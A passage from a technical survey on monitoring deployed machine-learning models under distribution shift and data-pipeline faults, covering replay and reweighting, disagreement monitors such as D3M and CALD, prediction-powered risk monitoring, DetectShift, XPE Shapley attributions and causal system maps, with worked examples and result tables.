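| Changed mapping | Source values and the resulting inputs | Convert the reference source values with the new mapping |
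| Workflow update | The software version for each row | Assign versions in the current proportions and recompute |

If a fault depends on something like the time of day, the replay has to reproduce that pattern too. For a changed mapping, engineers can do without the faulty code by estimating P(X*|source value) from deployment rows and drawing new inputs from it.

Replay handles the recording change. To handle the population change as well, the method reweights the reference cases using only variables that the fault has not affected, written A. For a score that is an average over cases, the full estimate is:

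Σ wᵢ × score(f(x̂ᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P_t(Aᵢ) / P_s(Aᵢ)

Here x̂ᵢ is reference case i after the replay and yᵢ is its original label. If the log identifies the faulty rows and they are a random sample, the rows that the fault missed can also help to estimate the weights.

The streaming service has 800 listeners, of whom 5% cancel, and 200 silent subscribers, of whom 40% cancel. Suppose 200 listeners really stop listening and then cancel at the silent subscribers' rate, while the join fails for a random half of all accounts. The service now has 600 listeners and 400 silent subscribers, but the log shows activity for only 300 accounts and zero for the other 700.

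Among the 500 accounts whose join worked, 60% are listeners, compared with 80% in the reference data. Reference listeners therefore get a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and silent subscribers a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2. Setting activity to zero for a random half of these reweighted cases reproduces the current data.

| | Cancellations among 300 active accounts | Cancellations among 700 zeros | Total |
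| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True number | 15 | 175 | 190 |
| Importance weighting | 15 | 280 | 295 |
| Optimal transport | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Replay and reweighting | 15 | 175 | 190 |

The combined method is exact here because the reference data cover the current values of A and because P(X, Y|A) has not changed. The second assumption can easily fail. If a stale snapshot makes every activity figure unreliable, the engineers may have only age and country left to weight on. Those weights account for a change in who subscribes, but not for a fall in listening among people of the same age and country.

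### Tests on fifteen datasets

Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve TableShift tasks and three datasets ordered by time. The time-ordered datasets are used to predict cancellations at a music service (Churn), the duration of taxi rides (Trip) and which loans will go unpaid (Default). The population changes were already in the data. For TableShift, the researchers varied how many cases in each batch came from the unfamiliar population, such as a different region. For the other three, they compared later weeks, days or months with an earlier reference period.

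They then added the six faults to the deployment data at two levels of severity. In one fault, a join failed for 25% or 50% of rows. In another, a listening snapshot went seven or fourteen days without an update. The models were linear models, boosted decision trees and neural networks. Importance weighting used a classifier trained on all the recorded inputs, with weights capped at 5.

The table gives average errors in estimated F1, multiplied by 100. The Trip task is to predict a number, so its rows give errors in the estimated mean absolute error of the logarithm of duration, also multiplied by 100. "Missing" covers missing fields and failed joins, "stale" covers old snapshots and lag, and "inconsistent" covers changed mappings and workflow updates. The "stale" category did not apply to TableShift and Default, which lack the necessary event histories.

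| Dataset and fault | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Replay only | Replay and reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TableShift, missing | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 3.95 | 2.63 |
| TableShift, inconsistent | 4.53 | 3.71 | 12.28 | 4.00 | 2.70 |
| Churn, missing | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 10.23 | 6.84 |
| Churn, stale | 11.37 | 16.96 | 16.22 | 11.57 | 8.46 |
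| Churn, inconsistent | 11.30 | 10.18 | 16.74 | 11.28 | 7.56 |
| Default, missing | 2.90 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.08 | 3.39 |
| Default, inconsistent | 3.33 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 3.18 | 3.41 |
| Trip, missing | 3.82 | 3.58 | 12.70 | 1.42 | 1.18 |
| Trip, stale | 1.67 | 1.54 | 13.40 | 1.46 | 1.30 |
| Trip, inconsistent | 13.09 | 12.83 | 12.65 | 1.99 | 1.37 |

Leest and colleagues also measured accuracy and AUROC for the classification tasks and two other scores for Trip. Replay with reweighting had the lowest error in 27 of the 30 combinations of dataset, fault type and score. Two of the exceptions were for F1 on Default, where assuming no change was best for missing data and replay alone was best for inconsistent data. The third was for AUROC on Churn with stale data, where importance weighting had a slightly lower error (6.43 against 6.55).

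On Trip, replay accounted for most of the improvement, especially for inconsistent data. On Churn, replay alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from reweighting because the population had changed so much. Even the combined method's F1 estimates on Churn were off by about 7 to 8 points on average, so a good deal of the population change evidently didn't show up in the unaffected variables.

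In nine of the ten rows, optimal transport did worse than assuming no change. Every test included a population change, which breaks optimal transport's assumption, and poor pairing probably added to the error. The method's errors on Trip were around 13 for every fault, including stale data, where assuming no change gave an error of 1.67.

The comparison favours replay, which was given the type of fault the researchers had introduced and the metadata to reproduce it, while importance weighting and optimal transport received only the reference data and the recorded deployment inputs. The simulated faults also affected rows in simple patterns that replay could copy. Leest and colleagues acknowledge that real incidents may be more complex, and that their pipelines had few steps between the source data and the model's inputs. They tested only tabular data, so the results may not apply to cameras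 or other sensors whose faults leave no entry in a log.

In a further experiment, they introduced four faults at once but specified only some of them for the method. Average error fell steadily as they specified more. With at least one specified, the method was more accurate than importance weighting for every dataset and score. Unidentified faults reduce accuracy in two ways, because the replay leaves them out and the inputs they corrupt still influence the weights. The experiment did not cover wrongly identified faults, such as a real drop in listening that an engineer mistakes for a failed join.

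### Estimating the gain from a repair

Replay can also estimate how much repairing a fault would help. Engineers run the test twice on the reweighted reference data, once with every known fault and once with that fault removed. The difference between the two scores is the estimated gain.

Reweighting improved these estimates for every dataset, fault type and score. For missing data on Churn, assuming no gain from repairs gave an average error of 3.25 points in the estimated F1 gain, replay alone gave 2.36, and replay with reweighting gave 1.55. On TableShift, the corresponding errors were 2.14, 0.75 and 0.68. Replay with reweighting was better than assuming no gain in every case except AUROC on Churn with stale data.

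On TableShift, the errors in estimated F1 and accuracy grew as the reference and deployment populations became less alike, even with reweighting. When Leest and colleagues also used the deployment labels to compute the weights, the errors fell further, most of all for the most different populations. Weights based on the unaffected inputs alone had therefore not corrected for all of the relevant population change.

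They illustrate the method with twelve weeks of churn data, five simulated faults and labels that arrive after 37 days. In week 6, the join to the user-profile table failed for many rows, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a faulty payment mapping would have gained the most. In week 9, correcting the currency units would have gained the most by far. The combined method identified this repair but underestimated the gain, while replay without reweighting predicted that the repair would make the model slightly worse.

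Restoring the original data can lower the score. By week 12 the listening snapshot was badly out of date, but refreshing it would have lowered F1 because the model would have missed more cancellations, and the gain in precision would not have offset this.

The method also missed the sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, in a week when the cancellation rate was nearly double the previous week's. The cause is unknown, and neither the pipeline's metadata nor the unaffected inputs captured its effect on the model.

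## Alarms for harmful change and checks with fresh labels

Many changes in a model's inputs do no harm, and a monitor that raises an alarm for each of them gives engineers good reason to ignore it. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) tested monitors on 14 shifts in tabular, image and text data. The model's accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points under seven of the shifts, and fell by less or rose under the other seven. An MMD test with a 5% threshold raised an alarm on nearly every batch from five of the seven milder shifts, including one that raised accuracy by 9.4 points.

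### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the same reference data about equally well. Their predictions mostly match where reference cases are plentiful but can differ where cases are scarce, which makes the deployed model's prediction there partly arbitrary. More disagreement among these models on new inputs may therefore indicate more errors.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

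1. **Train.** Fit a neural network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over the score of each class, where an ordinary network gives a single score. The deployed model averages over this distribution.
2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of held-out reference inputs and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from the distribution. For each set, compute the share of inputs on which it differs from the deployed model, and record the largest share. Repeat for 1,000 batches.
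3. **Deploy.** Compute the largest share for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is among the top 10% of the recorded values.

Suppose that in 90% of reference batches of 50 inputs, no alternative model differs from the deployed model on more than 15 inputs. If one differs on 18 inputs in a new batch, D3M raises an alarm. The check needs no labels, and no training data after calibration. Detectron, an earlier disagreement monitor, must keep the training data and retrain models for every check.

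The guarantees apply to an idealised D3M that searches every model in a given class with a reference error no higher than a set limit. They assume two labels and covariate shift, with the same fixed rule determining the label from the input before and after the change. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed model more on the new inputs than on the old, the false-alarm rate stays close to the chosen 10%. If the largest disagreement has risen, the chance of detection approaches 100% with enough training cases and new inputs.

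A harmful shift can occur without raising the largest disagreement between the deployed model and the alternatives, and D3M is then not guaranteed to detect it. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 10% of reference cases. Alternatives with the same error rate can disagree with it on up to 20% of those cases. If its error rate rises to 15% and no alternative disagrees with it on more than 15% of the new inputs, D3M has no increase in disagreement to detect. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate.

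More disagreement doesn't prove harm either. The paper's lemma linking the two requires disagreement with some alternative model to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs and ε is a small error rate. But disagreement between two fixed models is the probability of a single event, so it cannot rise by more than κ, and the condition is impossible to meet unless κ and ε are both zero. The guarantee against false alarms therefore covers only shifts that leave the predictions no more uncertain, a narrower group than harmless shifts.

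### What the tests of D3M found

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. A heart-disease model trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary received data from patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. A model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, received CIFAR-10.1, a newer set gathered in a similar way. In Camelyon17, a model that detects cancer in lymph-node images received images from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. The table shows how often each monitor raised an alarm, with a 10% threshold.

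| Monitor and batch size | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier of old and new inputs, 50 | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel, 50 | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Model outputs, 50 | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Detectron, 50 | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M, 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| D3M, 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| D3M, 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10.1 results are the best evidence for disagreement monitoring, because the input tests did no better than chance there. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. The D3M figures exclude runs with a false-alarm rate above 10% on held-out reference data, and the researchers chose D3M's settings partly for high detection rates on the shifted data.

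A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100% throughout this table, so these scores don't show whether D3M ignores harmless changes. The researchers tested that with records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals. A model trained on admissions before 2018 predicted death within 14 days, and its performance hardly changed in later half-years up to 2021. D3M raised few alarms over that period, fewer than the other monitors. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and later mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8%, compared with 0.8% for the younger group. Performance fell clearly, and every monitor detected the change, so D3M's advantage on these records was that it raised fewer false alarms.

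The 2026 study of 14 shifts introduced a related monitor, CALD. It briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its predictions on a new batch while staying correct on labelled reference cases. CALD raises an alarm if the model can easily do both. With the better of two models, it detected six of the seven harmful shifts at least 99% of the time and raised no alarm at least 76% of the time on five of the milder ones. On the other two milder shifts, it raised an alarm for practically every batch. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues explain why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. Accuracy changes only if the inputs the model gets wrong become more or less common, and without labels a monitor can't identify those inputs.

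Their 4.8-point limit came from the sampling error in their accuracy estimates, so they counted a fall of 4.5 points as benign, though a hospital might consider it harmful. *USAD* (2026), which introduces a detector for images altered to fool a model, uses CIFAR-10.1 as its example of a benign shift. D3M's developers count the same shift as harmful, and accuracy fell by 12.4 points on it in the tests of CALD. Someone has to decide how much lost accuracy is acceptable before "harmful" has a definite meaning.

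### Which faults disagreement would reveal

Suppose a model diagnoses an infection above 38°C, and any cut-off from 37.8 to 38.2°C fits the reference data about as well. Models with these cut-offs disagree only about patients whose readings fall in that range. If the thermometer starts reading two degrees high, healthy patients at 37°C are recorded at 39°C, and all the models diagnose an infection. The models now disagree only about patients whose true temperature is around 36°C. If there are fewer of them than there used to be patients at 38°C, disagreement falls even though nearly every healthy patient is wrongly diagnosed with an infection.

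Silently stored zeros cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, half of the X values become zero, which raises the model's error rate from 20% to 35%. All good alternatives still predict 0 for a zero and 1 for a one, so they agree with the deployed model as much as before. Filling gaps with an average may even reduce disagreement by moving patients towards the middle of the reference data. The hospital records contained gaps filled in this way, but the experiments never changed which values were missing.

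| Cause | Likely effect on disagreement | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More cases of a kind rare in the reference data | Rises | Tested with age groups |
| Selection that changes the labels but not the distribution of inputs | None | Follows from the method |
| Sensor offset within the familiar range | Small, or a fall | Inference |
| New staining and imaging | Rises | Tested on Camelyon17, where the patients also changed |
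| Missing values stored as zeros or averages | Small, or a fall | Inference |

CALD's developers say that label shift, concept shift and engineering errors are outside its scope. Another option is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind by Amoukou and colleagues. An offset thermometer could mislead such a monitor too, because the error predictor would have learned how often the model was wrong at each reading before the fault.

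### Combining a few true labels with many synthetic ones

Since no label-free monitor works for every kind of shift, it can be worth paying for a few labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with synthetic labels from a second model, or from the deployed model itself. Their estimate of the deployed model's average loss is:

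η × (synthetic loss on unlabelled cases) + (true loss on labelled cases) − η × (synthetic loss on labelled cases)

Each term in brackets is an average, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. Suppose the deployed model's predictions differ from the synthetic labels on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the predictions differ from the synthetic labels in 13% and from the true labels in 20%. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 12% + 20% − 13%, or 19%.

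If the labelled and unlabelled cases are random samples of the current data, the two synthetic terms cancel on average, however bad the synthetic labels are. The estimate is therefore unbiased even with sensor faults, selection effects or missing values. Good synthetic labels make it more precise. With a correlation of 0.75 between true and synthetic losses and 15 unlabelled cases per labelled one, the best η roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of labels would.

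A fault can remove this advantage. If it silently stores zeros, a labelling model that learned from the same input would agree with the deployed model on every case. Both synthetic terms would then be zero, and the estimate would be the error rate on the labelled cases alone, which would still average the correct 35%.

The monitor tracks average loss since deployment began. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on this average exceeds an upper bound on the reference loss by more than a chosen tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the reference loss by more than the tolerance, the chance of any false alarm stays below a chosen level, however long the monitor runs.

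Averaging over the whole deployment makes the monitor slow to respond to a late fault. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, with a tolerance of 5 points. The average takes another 333 steps to pass 15%, so even a monitor with perfect knowledge would have to wait that long. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure to detect lasting damage rather than brief lapses.

In the tests, the monitor used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step, with up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. One test added increasing noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without labels raised no alarm.

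In another test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without them. With a better labelling model, the average time to an alarm fell from 509 steps with the weakest of five to 450 with the strongest. Synthetic labels shortened the delay between passing the limit and the alarm by 20% for the photographs and 12% for the questions, so most of the protection came from the true labels. A third test used a radio receiver, which gets true labels whenever the transmitter sends symbols that the receiver already knows.

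### Testing each distribution separately

A rise in loss doesn't identify what changed. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use fresh labels to test each distribution on its own. Their method, DetectShift, needs different deployment data for different tests:

- P(X) requires only unlabelled inputs.
- P(Y) requires labels, but not the inputs that go with them.
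- P(Y|X), P(X|Y) and P(X, Y) require inputs with their labels.

DetectShift measures each change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over deployment data of the logarithm of new density divided by old density. It is zero if nothing has changed. A classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones supplies the density ratio, as in importance weighting. The divergences add up in two ways:

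KL(X, Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

DetectShift can therefore estimate the change in P(Y|X), where X is the recorded input, by subtracting the change in P(X) from the total change. The table gives exact values for the four changes in the running example.

| Cause of the change | KL(X) | KL(Y\|X) | KL(Y) | KL(X\|Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor reads 1 too high | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.50 |
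| Population mean rises by 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sensor adds noise of variance 1 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.60 |
| True values spread out to variance 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Unlabelled inputs only let us compute the KL(X) column, which is the same for the offset and the harmless rise in the population mean. The KL(Y|X) column differs between the two, so it directly checks for covariate shift.

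The labels still can't prove that the sensor is at fault. Suppose the population mean has risen by 1, the sensor is fine, and each true value now has a label 1 lower than before. Recorded inputs and labels would then have the same joint distribution as under the sensor offset. Someone has to check the sensor to tell these two explanations apart.

To test whether a change is larger than chance would produce, DetectShift recomputes the divergence many times on altered data. For P(X), P(Y) and P(X, Y), this is an ordinary permutation test. For P(X|Y), it swaps cases between the old and new datasets only if they have the same label. For P(Y|X), it replaces the new labels with random draws from a fitted model of the label given the input. The first four tests keep false alarms at the chosen rate, but errors in the fitted model can add false alarms to the P(Y|X) test. The method assumes that the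 reference data cover every kind of deployment case.

Maia Polo and colleagues mixed increasing numbers of handwritten digits from a second collection, USPS, into the MNIST digits. The tests detected changes in P(X) and P(X|Y), but not clearly in P(Y) or P(Y|X). This pointed to covariate shift, and a classifier trained with importance weights did predict the mixed digits better than one trained without them. Each test used only about 300 cases from each dataset, so it could have missed a small change in P(Y|X).

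They also studied monthly credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020. The inputs changed steadily from the start. From February 2020, as the pandemic approached, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up a larger share of the total change. The researchers suspect that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment periods, were responsible. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months, so a lender running these tests at the time would have waited months for February's result.

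### When fresh labels mislead

All these methods can give wrong results if the labelled cases are not a random sample. For example, if annotators skip the unreadable images from a damaged camera, the error rate on the labelled images is too low. Synthetic labels correct this only to the extent that they differ from the model's predictions more often on the unreadable images than on the others.

Selective labelling can also look like a change in P(Y|X). In the earlier selection example, 20% of cases with X = 0 are positive. If positive cases are three times as likely to be labelled promptly, 43% of the labelled cases with X = 0 will be positive. DetectShift would report that P(Y|X) had changed, although only the labelling differs.

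Delayed labels can have the same effect. Suppose 20 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. After a week, customers have reported five of them, and the bank has not yet confirmed any payment as legitimate. Analysts would estimate a fraud rate of 100% if they counted only labelled payments, or 0.5% if they treated every unlabelled payment as legitimate. The true rate is 2%. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) tested both shortcuts in simulations where labels arrived much faster for one class than for the other. Classifiers trained either way still had an excess error of about 0.025 with 6,400 cases. Weighting cases by the chance that their label had arrived brought the excess close to zero.

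*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* uses the model's calibrated probabilities to count each case until its label arrives. In tests on real data, this recovered recall (the share of positives that the model finds) in some settings, but only partly corrected precision, specificity and F1. The correction is only as accurate as the probabilities. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, estimates based on them typically overstate performance after a concept shift.

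Even with complete labels, a rising error rate can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose a model misses 40% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate payments. If fraud rises from 10% to 30% of payments, the model's error rate rises from 8.5% to 15.5%, although it recognises each class as well as before. The *Temporal Algebraic Framework* treats an alarm in this case as false and monitors recall and specificity, which label shift leaves unchanged. A bank that cares about total errors would still want to know about the rise, but its model may need only a new threshold.

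Choosing cases for labelling at random and waiting for all their labels avoids the bias from selection and delay, but waiting too long can increase error. In another simulation in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, early labels were often wrong, but a longer wait left fewer usable cases within a fixed collection period. The excess error fell from 0.068 with no wait to almost zero after six time units, then rose as the sample shrank.

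## Tracing a loss of accuracy to particular inputs

When a model becomes less accurate, an engineer needs to know which inputs to check. A hospital model may receive dozens of measurements, and several may have changed at once, some of them harmlessly. Decker and colleagues formulated their label-preservation assumption to address this problem. Their method, Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE), estimates without new labels how much a shift has raised the model's loss, and divides the increase among the inputs.

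### How XPE divides the loss

XPE works in four steps:

1. Pair each deployment case with a reference case by optimal transport. With equal numbers of each, the pairing is usually one-to-one.
2. Give the deployment case its partner's label.
3. Undo part of the shift. Replace some of the deployment case's inputs with its partner's values, run the model, and score the prediction against the borrowed label. Repeat this for different subsets of inputs.
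4. Share out the total change in loss among the inputs by their Shapley values.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In XPE, the team members are the inputs. Let v(K) be the loss when only the inputs in the set K have shifted and the others have their partner's values. With d inputs, the share of input i is a sum over every set K that leaves i out:

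φᵢ = Σ_K [|K|! (d − |K| − 1)! / d!] × [v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K)]

The Shapley value of input i is the change in loss when that input shifts, averaged over all possible orders in which the inputs can shift one at a time.

In this invented example, a thermometer reads 2°C too high and a heart monitor reads 20 beats per minute too high. A healthy patient has readings of 39°C and 100 beats per minute, and optimal transport matches them to a patient with readings of 37°C and 80 beats per minute who had no infection. The loss here is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer.

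| Inputs that have shifted | Temperature | Heart rate | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 37°C | 80 | 0.10 |
| Temperature only | 39°C | 80 | 0.50 |
| Heart rate only | 37°C | 100 | 0.20 |
| Both | 39°C | 100 | 0.80 |

If temperature shifts first, it adds 0.40 and heart rate then adds 0.30. If heart rate shifts first, it adds 0.10 and temperature then adds 0.60. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 0.50 for temperature and 0.20 for heart rate, and they add up to the whole rise of 0.70.

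An input's share of the rise in loss does not measure how much repairing that input would reduce the loss. Fixing only the thermometer would cut the loss by 0.60, from 0.80 to 0.20, and fixing only the heart monitor would cut it by 0.30. These reductions add up to more than the total rise because each fault raises the loss more when the other is present.

The shares also depend on the borrowed label. Suppose both instruments work and the patient has a fever and an infection. Replacing the partner's readings with the patient's then lowers the loss, scored against the correct label, from 0.90 to 0.20, so the shares are −0.50 and −0.20. XPE would still give +0.50 and +0.20, attributing an increase in loss to the two readings that led the model to the right answer.

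### Uncertainty in place of labels, and two baselines

Decker and colleagues also propose Explanatory Performance Proxy Estimation (XPPE), a variant that needs no labels. It replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's output, −Σ p log p over the classes, which is highest when the model gives every class the same probability. XPPE still pairs cases and undoes the shift in subsets of inputs, but its shares explain a change in the model's uncertainty rather than its loss. Decker and colleagues suggest that XPPE can do better than XPE when a shift doesn't preserve labels.

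Uncertainty is an imperfect proxy for error. In the example, XPPE gives temperature a share of 0.18 and heart rate about −0.01, so it does not identify the faulty heart monitor as a cause of the loss. This happens because, once the temperature has shifted, the faulty heart rate raises the model's predicted probability of infection from 50% to 80%, which lowers its uncertainty but increases its loss.

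The experiments compare both methods with two baselines that use ordinary Shapley values, which divide a prediction, rather than a loss, among the inputs. *Local attribution difference* computes these values for a deployment case and its partner and takes the absolute difference for each input. *Attribution × shift* computes them for the deployment case and keeps only those for inputs whose distribution has changed according to a KS test. Neither baseline checks whether the change reduced the model's accuracy, which can stay the same even when an important input shifts.

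### Simulated camera faults

In the first experiment, Decker and colleagues applied eight corruptions to four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, organs in medical scans, and chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. The corruptions included fog, random noise, spatter and a zigzag line. They tested LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on 500 images from each set.

*Shift-faithfulness* measures how well the shares match the real damage. It is the correlation, across random groups of 64 pixels, between the improvement in loss when a group is restored and the sum of that group's shares. The other main measure is the ratio of remaining damage to the shift's original damage after the 5% of pixels with the largest shares are removed from each image and the model is retrained. A value of 1 means removal did not help, and a higher value means the damage grew. The faithfulness figures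 below are averages over the eight corruptions.

| Image set | Faithfulness: XPE | XPPE | Better baseline | Damage remaining: XPE | XPPE | Better baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 1.87 |
| Clothing | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Organs | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Pneumonia | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 2.00 |

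XPE had the highest faithfulness in 31 of the 32 combinations of image set and corruption. Its scores were highest, from 0.68 to 0.82, on corruptions that affect scattered or local pixels, such as dots and zigzags. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.72 for changes in brightness, contrast and fog, which affect the whole image.

On the pneumonia images, removing the flagged pixels hardly helped, and the cause is unclear. The blame may have been spread over too many pixels for removing 5% of them to help. The paper's *complexity* score measures that spread as the entropy of the pixels' shares of the blame, but XPE's average score was 4.64 for both the pneumonia and the clothing images, and removal eliminated 80% of the damage on the clothing images. XPE can rank pixels fairly well by how much they harm the existing model without identifying a few whose removal would make a retrained model robust.

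The experiment suits label preservation well, because the object usually remains recognisable. As mentioned earlier, more than 85% of the borrowed labels were correct.

However, the faithfulness scores may be too favourable. The definition restores pixels from the true clean image, but the paper's appendix describes restoring them from the estimated one. If the experiments used the estimated image, an incorrect pairing would affect the shares and the test in the same way, so the score would not fully reflect the error. Decker and colleagues also left out images whose estimated loss had barely changed.

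An engineer could use a map of pixel shares to decide where to clean a lens or which model to deploy. On X-rays without pneumonia, XPE's largest shares fell on corrupted spots inside the lungs, where the corruption resembled signs of disease. Of two digit models, LeNet was affected mainly by corruption close to the digit, while a simpler network was also affected by marks near the edge of the image.

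### A speech model trained only on men

The speech experiment used recordings of people saying the digits zero to nine. Decker and colleagues trained a network on 12 men, then tested it on 12 new speakers who were all men, half women, or all women. To make the shares easier to read, they divided the sound below 1,024 Hz into 32 frequency bands and computed one share per band.

Men's voices typically have a pitch between 85 and 155 Hz, and women's between 165 and 255 Hz. If the shift harms the model by changing the mix of male and female speakers, more of the total share should fall within these ranges as the proportion of women rises. This happened for XPE and XPPE but not for the two baselines.

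This experiment shows that the shares moved in the expected direction, but it tests less than the image experiment because it doesn't compare them with the actual damage in each band. A microphone with a hum at 150 Hz might produce a similar pattern, so the engineer needs other evidence to conclude that the training data lacked women.

Label preservation is plausible here because men and women said the same ten digits. The pairing is riskier because it compares activations inside a network trained only on men's voices. If the network classifies a woman's "nine" as "five", her recording may have activations like those of a man saying "five" and be given his label. The borrowed label would then agree with the mistaken prediction and hide the loss of accuracy. The paper reports the accuracy of borrowed labels only for images, but XPPE's similar result suggests that the pattern does not depend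 on borrowed labels.

### Missing values filled with an average

For the tabular experiment, Decker and colleagues used four datasets and two models, boosted decision trees and a neural network. They chose a column at random, deleted 25% of its values in 500 test cases, and filled the gaps with the column's training-set average. They then correlated the column's share in each case with the true change in that case's loss.

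| Method | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Results above 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XPE | 0.03 | 0.43 | 2 of 8 |
| XPPE | −0.02 | 0.42 | 5 of 8 |
| Local attribution difference | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0 of 8 |
| Attribution × shift | −0.15 | 0.06 | 0 of 8 |

XPE beat both baselines in all eight combinations, which the paper presents as evidence that the method reliably indicates the damage. But most of the correlations are very weak. In a single sample of 500 independent cases, chance often produces correlations of up to about 0.09, and five of XPE's eight results are below that.

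We would expect poor results here because the method assumes that the change to the inputs follows a single map. Filling gaps with an average breaks that assumption, as the partial join failure does, and it also merges different true values into one.

Suppose a single input follows N(0, 1) and a quarter of its values are replaced by 0. Optimal transport pairs the values in order, so it matches all the filled cases to reference values between −0.32 and 0.32, although three quarters of the lost values were outside that range. It also changes correct readings, moving a reading of 1 to 1.18. XPE therefore underestimates the damage in many filled cases and attributes damage to intact ones. Other inputs can improve the pairing, but only as far as they predict the missing value.

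XPPE did better than XPE in four combinations, worse in three and equally well in one. It avoids the borrowed labels but uses the same pairing, so it also has this problem.

### Separating the scanner from the annotator

XPE attributes a loss of accuracy to inputs, but a faulty input can have several causes. Another approach attributes the loss to the processes that produce the data, which requires knowing what those processes are. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes the data as a set of distributions, such as how common each kind of patient is and how the label depends on the inputs. The method uses importance weighting to estimate performance if only some of these distributions had changed, then computes a Shapley value for each distribution.

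*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies this to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. Performance can fall because a different scanner produced the images or a different expert drew the reference outlines. A separate classifier estimates the weights for each of these two processes, which are the factors in the Shapley calculation, as temperature and heart rate were above.

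Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. In one experiment, they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's. In the other, they trained on three centres and tested on the fourth. The figures are mean contributions to the change in the Dice score, with standard deviations. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines on a scale from 0 to 100.

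| What changed | Share of the image process | Share of the annotation process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator | 1.6 ± 7.1 | 7.4 ± 8.9 |
| Imaging centre | 6.5 ± 9.1 | 2.6 ± 5.8 |

The method attributed the larger share to the intended process both times, but the standard deviations exceed the means, so the attribution for a single case or pair of annotators could easily be wrong. The sample is also small for estimating importance weights. Gordaliza and colleagues suspect that the remaining shares arose because annotators labelled different cases or changed their habits over time. They recommend checking the method on synthetic data with known causes.

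A change of annotator can change the labels without changing the inputs. If a new expert outlined the same scans, XPE would find no shift in the images, give each scan its old outline, and report no loss. The causal method can detect the change because it uses outlines from both settings. A lower score may then mean only that the model's outlines agree less with the new expert, not that they have become worse for patients.

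### Following a shift back through the system

Software faults often affect many inputs together. If a failed join empties ten columns, XPE divides the loss of accuracy among all ten, although only the join needs repair. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording how each value in a system depends on others, so that engineers can trace a change to its source.

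Their example is a company that tries to keep its customers by sending them offers. One model predicts who will leave, staff rules decide whom to contact, and a second model ranks the possible offers. If the rankings shift, the engineers consult three views of the system in turn:

1. The system view contains only the output of each main part. If the contact decisions have changed while the predicted risks have not, someone may have changed the contact policy, and the ranking model now sees different customers. If customers' recorded activity has changed, the engineers look at the data pipeline.
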